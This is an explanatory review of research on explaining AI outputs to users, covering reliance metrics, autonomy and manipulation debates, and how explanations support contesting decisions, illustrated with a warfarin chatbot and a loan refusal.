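# Explaining AI inferences to users: do adaptive explanations and self-critique help people contest the output?

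## What is explained, who adjusts it, and how studies keep score

AI systems now give reasons along with their answers. A chatbot that recommends a drug lists the grounds for it. A program that scores loan applications highlights the figures that most affected the score. A reasoning model, which writes intermediate text before it answers, shows the user that text (the reasoning trace) or a summary of it. Computer scientists group all of this under explainable AI (XAI). These systems explain their inferences. An inference is whatever the system concludes from its input, whether an answer, a prediction, a decision, or a guess about the user.

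The usual hope is that users who can see the grounds for an answer will catch its mistakes. But explanations can also persuade users to accept a wrong answer, since a system that can write fluent reasons for a right answer can generally write them for a wrong one too. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on the kind of explanation, who can adjust it and, less obviously, how researchers score the results.

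### One wrong answer, explained five ways

Suppose a woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot wrongly says yes. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the standard advice is to avoid it unless a doctor has agreed.

A one-sided explanation gives reasons only for the system's answer. Here, the reasons might be that ibuprofen needs no prescription, that it works well on joint pain, and that most adults tolerate a short course. These are true, but they wouldn't lead her to think about the warfarin.

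A two-sided explanation (some papers call it a dual explanation) gives reasons both for and against the answer. In the ibuprofen example, the reasons against are that the drug irritates the stomach lining and hampers the platelets that help blood to clot, which is a risk for someone whose blood already clots slowly. A counter-explanation gives only reasons why the answer may be wrong.

A self-critique is the model's own written account of possible faults in its output, for instance that the answer ignored the other medicines on the user's list. The model can use the critique to revise its answer before the user sees anything. Or the system can show the critique alongside the answer, and the user then has to decide how much to trust a "yes" that comes with a doubt.

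With a user-steered explanation, she changes the content, the level of detail or the inputs herself, by using controls or asking questions. She might ask whether the warfarin matters, or delete it from her list of medicines and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, that strongly suggests the warfarin played no part. Deleting it is a better test than reading more text, but she has to suspect the warfarin first.

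A system-adapted explanation is one that the system selects or rewords based on a user model, which is its estimate of things like the user's age, expertise or trust in the system. Swapping "anticoagulant" for "blood thinner" is a harmless example. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) went further and tested supporting explanations that appeared when a user's trust was low. The hypothesis was that people would then reject fewer good recommendations without an equal increase in the bad ones they accepted. That may well be true on average. In the warfarin case, though, the user is right to have low trust, and a chatbot that answered her hesitation with more reasons in favor would be pushing her to accept advice she was right to doubt.

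User-steered and system-adapted explanations differ in who decided what the woman would read. They can look identical on the screen, and product pages tend to describe both as personalized.

### Two people who might object

Suppose the knee gets worse, and her insurer uses a model to help decide whether to pay for a scan. The model recommends refusal and a claims clerk approves it. The clerk, as the system's user, could easily have ignored the recommendation. The woman is the person the decision is about, so ignoring it doesn't help her. She needs grounds to challenge it and someone with the power to reverse it, though whether she has a legal right to either varies from place to place.

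She can also respond in two ways. Contesting means challenging the output as mistaken so that it is corrected or overturned, for example because her file records a scan last year that she never had. Recourse means accepting the decision as valid and changing her circumstances to get a different one, such as by completing six weeks of physiotherapy and applying again. An explanation can be useful for one and useless for the other. From "The insurer would have approved this claim after a course of physiotherapy", she can learn what to do next, but not that her file contains an error.

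Nearly all the experiments study people in the clerk's position. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 papers on settings where an AI system offers a prediction or recommendation and a person can follow or ignore it. The tasks include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, approving loans and flagging possible child maltreatment, all of which affect someone other than the person deciding. Typically the participant plays the judge or lender, and the defendant or borrower is only a row in a dataset. Even for users, there is little research on contesting the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and listed the ability to contest or change that advice among the under-explored topics.

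The standard scores measure whether users accept or reject an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about contesting. A user who accepts a wrong answer has not challenged it, but one who rejects it may have seen the fault or may just reject a lot of answers.

### Counting what people accept

Trust is a poor starting point because it is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on the system correlated only moderately (r = .425) with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Self-reported reliance tended to be lower among participants who drew on the underlying evidence and higher among those who drew on the AI's explanations.

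The acceptance rate alone is not a much better measure. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct. A person who accepts seven of the ten has an acceptance rate of 70%, but her final accuracy is 100% if she accepts the seven correct ones and 40% if she accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three correct ones.

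The cure is to count right and wrong answers separately. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

- Over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown = F
- Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown = 1 − H
- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Over-reliance and false trust are easy to confuse because both count accepted errors. Over-reliance is the share of the system's errors that a person accepts, while false trust is the share of the outputs she accepts that are wrong. If she accepts everything from a system that is right 99% of the time, her over-reliance is 100% and her false trust is 1%. False trust falls whenever the system improves, even if she pays no more attention than before.

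None of these measures distinguishes a discerning person from a suspicious one. For that, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems like telling a faint tone from noise. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two standard formulas:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. Higher values mean that they tell the two apart better, whatever their general readiness to accept answers, which c measures. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies these measures to AI advice, where a negative c means that a person tends to accept the advice, a positive c that she tends to reject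 it, and zero that she leans neither way.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of them correctly, and three groups of users see the same answers, each through a different interface.

| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 21 | 12 | 16 |
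| Under-reliance | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 40% | 53% |
| False trust | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.90 | −0.29 | −0.46 |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 74% | 70% |

For Interface A, the calculation is z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. Final accuracy is the number of right answers people accepted plus the number of wrong answers they rejected (63 + 9 = 72). Rejected wrong answers count as correct because the questions are yes-or-no, so rejecting one answer means choosing the other. This method doesn't work for open questions, where people can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, the woman who rejects ibuprofen still doesn't know what to take.

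A designer who moved users from interface A to C could truthfully report that over-reliance fell from 70% to 53% and false trust from 25% to 22%, but d′ would be unchanged. Users of C are warier of all answers, rejecting seven more correct ones and five more wrong ones than users of A, and their final accuracy is the same as if they had accepted everything. Interface B also makes users warier, but most of the extra answers they reject are wrong, and d′ rises to 1.10.

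C is still the better interface if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one (seven divided by five). With warfarin it surely does, since a needless call to the pharmacist takes only ten minutes. A tendency to accept can also be useful. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice*, it improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt when the person is more accurate. Shifting people's bias can therefore be a good goal, but a blunt warning label might do that as well as any explanation, and a shift in bias doesn't show that people have become better at recognizing which answers are wrong.

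How A and C compare depends on the measure. They are equal on d′, which assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal spread. If we simply subtract F from H, C does better than A (27 points against 20). Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure that places the final accuracy on a scale from the worst to the best attainable at the given acceptance rate, and there C does a little worse than A (0.50 against 0.56). B comes first on all three. An improvement that shows up on only one measure of discrimination deserves some suspicion, and a study that publishes the four underlying counts lets readers check the others.

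Real experiments produce results like Interface C's, sometimes with the sign reversed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. The paper warns against reading this gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, people can raise this kind of score just by accepting more of it.

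Benk and Miller found a shift in bias that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. All but an unaided group had help from GPT-4 outputs fixed at 70% accuracy. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying a theme was present than people who worked unaided (c fell by 0.19), and the drop was largest, at 0.34, when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a similar c to the unaided group. A "hit" in this experiment is a correctly spotted theme, so c measures readiness to say that a theme is present. This is related to readiness to accept the AI's answer, which c measures in the table above, but the two are not the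 same.

### When people answer first

Someone who accepts the chatbot's answer may have already believed it, so many experiments ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this design in 20 of their 22 studies. The simplest measure it allows is the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions that users changed to agree with the system, divided by the number on which they first disagreed with it. For numerical estimates, the counterpart is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice.

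The switch rate has the old defect of lumping good and bad advice together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split it into two measures that have since become common:

- Relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user was first wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user was first right and the AI wrong

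Both leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, on the argument that when all the answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment.

The argument is reasonable, but it changes the numbers a lot. Suppose the users of Interface A had first written down their own answers, and were right on 45 of the 70 questions that the AI got right and on 15 of the 30 that it got wrong. They then disagreed with the AI on 40 questions, of which the AI was right on 25 and the users on 15. Suppose also that nobody drops an answer that the AI confirms. To reach the totals in the table, users must have switched to right advice 18 times out of 25 (a relative AI reliance of 72%) and kept their own right answer 9 times out of 15 (a relative self-reliance of 60%). Overall, they switched in 24 of the 40 disagreements, a switch rate of 60%.

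A percentage for over-reliance means very little unless the reader knows what the study divided by, because the same choices by the same users can give very different rates. Users accept 21 of the 30 wrong answers they are shown, or 70%. Of the 15 wrong answers they first disagreed with, they accept 6, or 40%. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides those same 6 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance differently, as an overall acceptance rate above the AI's accuracy. By that definition, the users of Interface B are under-reliant because they accept 68 answers from a system that is right 70 times, even though they accept 40% of its errors.

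The excluded cases are also the ones where a challenge is least likely. If the woman already believed that ibuprofen was fine, the chatbot's yes confirms her mistake. Getting her to reconsider that shared error would be about the most an explanation could achieve. In Raees and Papangelis's comparison of scoring schemes, this outcome (person wrong, AI wrong, final decision right) counts as a success under the older approach, which scores only final decisions. The scheme of Schemmer and colleagues does not score it.

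Used alone, relative self-reliance also can't distinguish people who recognize wrong advice from people who rarely change their answers. In the experiment that introduced the measure, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice designed to be right exactly half the time. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had weighed most in the AI's classification. Without highlighting, people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice. But these participants switched to correct advice only 30% of the time, about as often as they switched to wrong advice (28%). This looks much more like a habit of sticking with first answers than an ability to spot errors.

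With highlighting, the figures were 39% for right advice and 31% for wrong, so the gap did widen, which is mildly encouraging. The paper argues that people cannot simply have become more accepting of advice, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But it did fall from 71.9% to 69.5%, and a sample of this size could easily miss a real drop. The rise in relative AI reliance was itself borderline significant (p = .05). Final accuracy with highlighting was 56%, on a task where random guessing would get 50%.

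People outside the laboratory also seldom write down an answer before they consult a chatbot. They ask because they don't have one. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this objection to studies that ask for an answer first, and add that people may anchor on their initial guess, which would make them look more independent than they are. Neither design is clearly right, because asking first lets researchers see whether the AI changed a person's answer, but skipping that step is closer to ordinary use.

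Chatbots pose another problem for all of these measures, which were developed for systems that output a single label. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, may support two options at once, and may shape a person's thinking over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. They ask whether a user who agrees with the model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation has relied on it. They suggest adding measures such as how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, whether she checked any sources, and whether she got the outcome she wanted days or weeks later.

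### Measuring autonomy

Everything so far concerns whether people end up with correct answers. Autonomy, by contrast, means forming and acting on judgments that are one's own and that one would endorse on reflection, though philosophers disagree about most of the terms in that definition. Researchers have a few ways to measure it, all indirect.

The easiest measure is to ask people how much control they felt they had. A related measure is the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own intention brought about an action and its result. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) points out that self-reports capture only the agency people perceive, and that no direct measure exists for the agency they actually had. A design can make people feel in control without giving them control. Many elevators have a close-door button that does nothing,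 and Adenuga and Dodge cite research on social media in which users were more satisfied when controls were present, whether or not the controls worked. A user-steered explanation could therefore score very well on perceived control even if its slider did nothing.

Need-satisfaction scales come from self-determination theory, an account of motivation that treats autonomy as a basic human need. People rate how far they agree with statements about acting from choice or feeling pressured. The scales give more detail than a single question about control, but they still measure only what people report feeling, so they may not detect skillful persuasion that doesn't feel like pressure.

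Researchers can study autonomy without asking people how much control they felt. They record a person's opinion before and after she reads the AI's explanation, and measure how often she keeps it or how far it moves. These measures are hard to interpret on their own, because someone who changes her mind in response to a good argument is exercising her autonomy, and someone who keeps her view may only be stubborn. Opinion change provides some evidence about autonomy when researchers also vary the quality of the reasons, or ask later whether the person still stands by the change.

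Raees and Papangelis report that the reliance experiments they reviewed seldom measured agency loss. Their list of the subjective measures used includes trust, confidence, mental demand and enjoyment, but no scale for control or autonomy. In practice, researchers have to use accuracy and reliance as proxies.

Accuracy is a partly useful stand-in for good judgment. A person who cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one will struggle to make the answer her own, and an explanation that lowers her d′ has very probably not helped her judgment. But accuracy can also rise simply because users defer to the system. If a system is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts everything scores 95%, and one who thinks hard about each answer may well score less. And a correct final answer does not show that the person weighed the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work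 in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. It also notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, in which case over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined here, cannot be measured.

Even in medicine, reliance scores are a loose measure of whether people think for themselves. Suppose the chatbot had correctly told the woman that paracetamol was safe for her, but she decided to put up with the sore knee because she would rather not take another tablet. Her choice doesn't suggest that she failed to think for herself, but a reliance experiment would record it as under-reliance.

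## Conceptual arguments about autonomy and the grounds for a challenge

The usual argument that explanations support autonomy starts from the fact that users have information the system lacks. The woman on warfarin knows which medicines she takes and how much risk she would accept for a day without pain. If the chatbot answers only "yes", she can't tell whether the answer reflects either, so she can only obey it or ignore it. If she sees the reasons, she can check them against her own knowledge and values, which makes her decision more her own.

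How much this proves depends on what makes a decision one's own. Procedural accounts of autonomy look at how the person reached the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the common idea that autonomous people live by reasons and motives that they take as their own and that are not the product of manipulation. On this view, a misleading explanation can damage a person's autonomy even if it leads her to the right answer. Relational accounts also look at the people and institutions around her. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions one version, Anderson's idea of the social "scaffolding" that people need to live autonomously, which includes technology and the built environment. The two kinds of account overlap, but an honest list of reasons could meet the procedural standard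 while a relational theorist would still ask whether the woman can reach a pharmacist, or whether anyone at her insurer reads appeals.

Explanations also provide only part of what a person needs to decide for herself. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, divide decision-making into being well informed, having a range of options, and choosing among them free of outside pressure. Explanations mostly help with being informed. They might help with what the paper calls passive over-reliance, where someone relies on a system out of overconfidence or weariness, but they do very little about forced over-reliance, where people have to use the system or face exclusion.

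### Persuasion, overload and dummy controls

People can accept reasons without checking them. A critic can therefore argue that an explanation persuades users whether or not it informs them, and that it is too generous to call their agreement autonomous.

The best reply is that persuasion and autonomy are compatible. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define rational persuasion as a transparent appeal to reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. A person who changes her mind because of a good argument can say what persuaded her and stand by her new view. But Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The one-sided case for ibuprofen uses facts this way, since its reasons are all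 true and openly stated but the omission is hidden. So the reply works for explanations that let users find out what was left out, and is much weaker for those that don't.

People may also get more reasons than they can use. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, have turned this worry into a mathematical model of "autonomy depletion". They treat autonomy as the subjective sense of control over one's decisions, and they suppose that explanations prompt people to second-guess their own reasoning, which uses up working memory. If A is the sense of control and I is the amount of information on display, then:

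- dA = μ(I)·A·dt + σ·A·dW
- μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05·I − 0.01·I²

μ is the trend, dW is random fluctuation and σ sets its size. With little information the trend is positive and the sense of control grows, but above I = 1.53 the trend is negative. The person stops using the AI's help once A drops to a floor, which is lower for people with more working memory. For someone who can hold four items in mind, the model predicts that they will stop after about 25 minutes at information level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

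This theory predicts that under heavy explanation the sense of control falls exponentially, that differences between people widen with time, that more information brings earlier disengagement, that people with more working memory last longer, and that the logarithm of the sense of control follows a normal distribution. Margondai and Mouloua report that simulations confirmed all five predictions. But the simulated users obeyed the model's own equations, so the agreement shows only that the mathematics is internally consistent, and tests on people were still under way when the paper appeared. Even the mathematics has a discrepancy. With no information, the formula gives an average sense of control of 2.72 after ten time units, while the paper's table gives 1.27.

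Information overload is a common experience, and we don't need a stochastic model to show that it exists. It is a good reason to keep explanations short and offer more detail on request, but a poor reason to withhold them, as the model's own results suggest. In a simulated comparison of three policies, users who received no information kept the greatest sense of control but made the worst decisions (a quality score of 4.1, against 7.8 under the policy that adapts to the user's state). Autonomy can't be the same as a sense of control, because people would then be most autonomous when the system tells them nothing.

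The same confusion makes dummy controls possible. Adenuga and Dodge's example is an elevator button that doesn't close the doors, where little is at stake. The stakes are higher when a bank refuses someone a loan and gives her a slider that changes the explanation from "simple" to "technical". Moving the slider doesn't change the refusal, and the feeling of agency may even use up the energy she would have put into a complaint.

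This counts against dummy controls and studies that measure only feelings, but not against controls in general, because it is possible to check whether a control does anything. If a user deletes warfarin from the list of medicines, the chatbot's answer may or may not change, and either result is informative as long as the system really reran the question. A relational account requires more, since a control can work as designed and still leave the user powerless if nobody will act on what she discovers with it. Margondai and Mouloua may well be right that people who feel helpless stop engaging, and the remedy is to give them some actual influence.

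### A system that thinks the user too trusting

Suppose the woman has accepted the chatbot's last twenty answers within seconds of reading them. The user model classes her as too trusting, so the system adds a counter-explanation about bleeding risk to its "yes" on ibuprofen. It would not have shown this to a more skeptical user. Experiments can test whether such adjustments reduce errors, but the adjustments could be disrespectful even if they do.

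Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". The influence on the woman is certainly hidden, but it is less clear that it subverts her power to decide, because it gives her a relevant fact. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting a person's vulnerabilities. The chatbot targets the woman's haste, but it compensates for that haste rather than exploiting it, so on balance this doesn't look like manipulation. A system that detected a hesitant user and withheld the objections from her would be a much clearer case. However, the same software can do both, and a user who sees only the final text can't tell which she is getting.

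Hidden influence may also occur without a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test the claim on people. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues cite the philosopher Noggle for the view that manipulation sometimes improves autonomy. So even if a study found that the woman reasoned better after the secret adjustment, it wouldn't show that the secrecy was acceptable.

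Disclosure removes the secrecy only if it is specific. A line in the settings such as "we personalize explanations" leaves this influence hidden. A note beside the answer could read: "You have been accepting answers quickly, so here are some reasons to doubt this one." She could then judge the system's estimate of her as well as its advice. Perhaps she accepted those twenty answers quickly because she already knew the subject. She might also dismiss the doubts as routine, which would make the adjustment less effective. A designer who keeps quiet for that reason is relying on the user not knowing, which is what worried Susser and colleagues. Margondai and Mouloua, whose theory recommends adapting explanations to a user's mental state, say that openness about the adapting, which they call "meta-transparency", may be ethically required.

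When a user consents to the adjustment, she sets its goal, even though the system still picks the text. Someone who says in advance "slow me down when I get careless" has made the later interruption part of her own plan, much as people ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. This consent is meaningful only if it covers the direction of the adjustment, because agreeing to extra doubts is very different from agreeing to extra reassurance. A company that earns more when users accept its advice has an obvious interest in obscuring that difference.

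An off switch lets a user change her mind later. If switching off the adjustment also removes the reasons against the answer, she gains privacy but gets worse information. It would be better to give her the standard two-sided explanation that everyone else can get. The switch is no use to an employee whose employer controls the setting, even if the screen displays it clearly. The people most likely to switch off the doubts are also probably the ones who trust the system too much, and some of them will accept wrong answers as a result. A designer could prevent this by leaving out the switch, but that would be paternalism, and according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, philosophers often treat autonomy as what should rule out paternalistic interference. With warfarin the stakes might justify some interference, but then the warning should go to everyone who takes the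 drug, however much they trust the system.

### One rejected loan

Like the woman whose insurer refused the scan, a rejected loan applicant needs evidence that would oblige someone else to change the decision.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what such evidence would have to show. In one example, they trained a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant) on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers to separate good credit risks from bad. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382.

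That looks absurd, since borrowing more should not make repayment more likely. But the tree is easy to criticize. Freiesleben and colleagues let it grow without limit to illustrate a model that fits its training data too closely, and it is right 68% of the time on a dataset where approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. They also picked the rejected applicant who was closest to an approval. The question is what even such an absurd result proves about the refusal.

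Freiesleben and colleagues judge the bank by its own aims. It wants to lend to people who will repay, and because it can't see the future it lends to anyone whose chance of repayment is above some threshold, say 60%. A decision can then be wrong in several ways:

| Kind of fault | What it means for this loan | Evidence that might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would in fact have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
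| Epistemically contestable | Given her true data, her real chance of repayment is above 60% | Wrong entries in her file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about her or about some very similar applicant | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is off for her or for some very similar applicant | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

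"Normatively" here means only by the bank's own standard, and the paper deliberately leaves aside whether that standard is fair. The faults at the top of the table give stronger grounds for reversal, but either of the top two can occur without the other. If her real chance of repayment is 50%, the refusal follows the bank's policy but is still a mistake if she would have repaid. If her real chance is 80%, the refusal breaks the policy even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

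Ordinary explanation methods point to the lower two faults. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as asking for 38 more. These different decisions conflict with the rule of thumb that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. If the rule applies here, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the wrong one could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

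Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a toy model. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repayment. The bank should lend to applicants above 0.5, but a faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2. Her counterfactual is an applicant just above 0.25, who gets a loan. She has found a real error, but the error is the other applicant's approval, and her own refusal is correct.

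LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many small variations on the applicant's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show the direction of each feature's effect on the output. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, the weight on the loan amount was positive, meaning that asking for more helped. This conflicts with the rule that a bigger loan is harder to repay. If that rule is right and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities for similar applicants must be off, though every decision may still be correct. In the toy model, an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and the estimate wrongly falls as her true chance rises. Both numbers are above 0.5, so she and everyone close to her correctly get the loan.

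Anchors are short lists of conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes for similar cases. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate them with a different applicant and a simpler tree, which refused all 83 training cases with certain kinds of checking account and a loan of more than 31.5 months. A rival rule of thumb would approve long loans to people with good savings, and ten training cases met both sets of conditions. If the rule of thumb is sound, the tree is wrong about some applicants of this sort, but not necessarily about the one who is complaining.

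All three results also depend on the rule of thumb being correct, and many such rules have exceptions. For example, a bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old very differently because only the 18-year-old can sign a contract.

In a negotiation, though, the applicant who asked for 1,344 is in a stronger position than the logic suggests. She can ask the bank which it wants to give up: the refusal, the approval at 1,382, or the rule that larger loans are harder to repay. Each choice is uncomfortable for the bank. It can still give up the approval and keep its refusal, so the question doesn't settle the case in her favor, but a loan officer who heard it would probably look at the file.

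### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is wrong data. If the applicant's file lists a debt she has paid off, and the model approves her once someone corrects the entry, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's output. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and run the model on corrected values.

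Disagreement between models is a subtler kind of evidence. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices yield models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models on the same data, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Then 60 models are wrong if she should be approved and 40 are wrong if she should be refused, so a model trained this way has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.

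Since that figure is the smaller share, it can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that the refusal is probably wrong, even when most of the models would approve her. If 90 of the 100 equally good models approve her and the bank happens to use one of the other ten, the guaranteed minimum is only 10%. The plain count is better evidence than the guaranteed minimum. With an even split, the bank has no better grounds for refusing her than for approving her. Reversing the refusal would still require someone to decide who should get the benefit of a tie, which is a question of fairness that adding more models can't settle. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that they are correct either, because they all learned from the same data and may all have learned the same mistake.

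The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model cannot take as input. A signed contract for a better job might be enough to push her chance of repayment over the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal here to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They prove that the best possible predictions from more evidence lead, on average, to no more wrong decisions than the best possible predictions from less. But real models don't make the best possible predictions, and a result about averages doesn't guarantee that more evidence will help in her case. A more awkward problem is that the bank has no model that includes the job contract, so she has to argue for how much it should count, and someone has to consider her argument. Even then, some mistakes can't be caught. If she is going to repay because she will win the lottery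 next year, no evidence she can produce today would show it.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, view counterfactuals somewhat more favorably, partly because they require less of them. They distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. By that standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 has grounds for a review, since approval at 1,382 surely raises a serious possibility of error, but she still doesn't have enough evidence to overturn the decision.

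The more important difference concerns discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, who was rejected by a hiring model that would have accepted him if he were white. His complaint is that his race made the difference, and the counterfactual shows this about his own case rather than a similar one. He doesn't need to show that he would have been good at the job or that the model misjudged his chances. So the claim that these methods reveal only an error in a similar case holds for complaints about accuracy, but not for complaints that the model used information it should not have used.

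Even then, a counterfactual may be only part of the case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose lawsuit alleged that employers had screened him out with personality tests. His complaint needs the counterfactual "If he had scored better on the test, he would have got an interview", but he would also have to connect the score to his condition and show that the condition doesn't matter for the job.

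Their other cases fit well with Freiesleben and colleagues' list. A health model flags Yaojun as likely to develop chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to challenge, and the overlooked diagnosis refutes it. Aisha's mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded her debts wrongly. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would alert her to the error, but one about her savings would not. She can't control which one the bank sends, so it would be simpler to show her the file.

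The main practical problem is who chooses the counterfactual, because every decision has many. Kenji would also have been hired with one more year of experience, and a company that wanted to avoid a lawsuit could truthfully tell him only that. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", a term from earlier work. Sending every counterfactual is impractical because there are too many. A proper check has to cover combinations of features as well as single ones, since a model might reject both a white woman and a Black man but accept a white man in otherwise identical circumstances. Three such features with one alternative value each give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

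Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know which questions are worth asking. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to test alternative inputs, and argue that European data protection law may already entitle them to do so. The number of questions has to be limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But a limit makes it more likely that an applicant will use up her questions without asking the right one. Case workers are important for this reason, but they are expensive.

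Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that the model makes the decision alone. But a clerk approved the insurer's refusal to pay for the knee scan. If the woman proves that the model's recommendation was mistaken, the clerk can reply that she had reasons of her own, which the woman can't discover by questioning the model.

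## Experiments on explanations that argue for the answer

The clerk who approved the insurer's refusal may have had her own reasons, or she may just have read the model's explanation and agreed with it. Most systems would give her a one-sided explanation. Experiments on people in her position show the effects of such explanations, and critiques and adaptive designs are meant to improve on those results.

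### Early results

In early studies, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Explanations could have produced that improvement just by persuading people to give up their own judgment.

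Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation (highlighted words for the reviews, a written argument for the logic questions). People with the AI's help were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, but showing explanations as well as confidence brought no measurable further improvement. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

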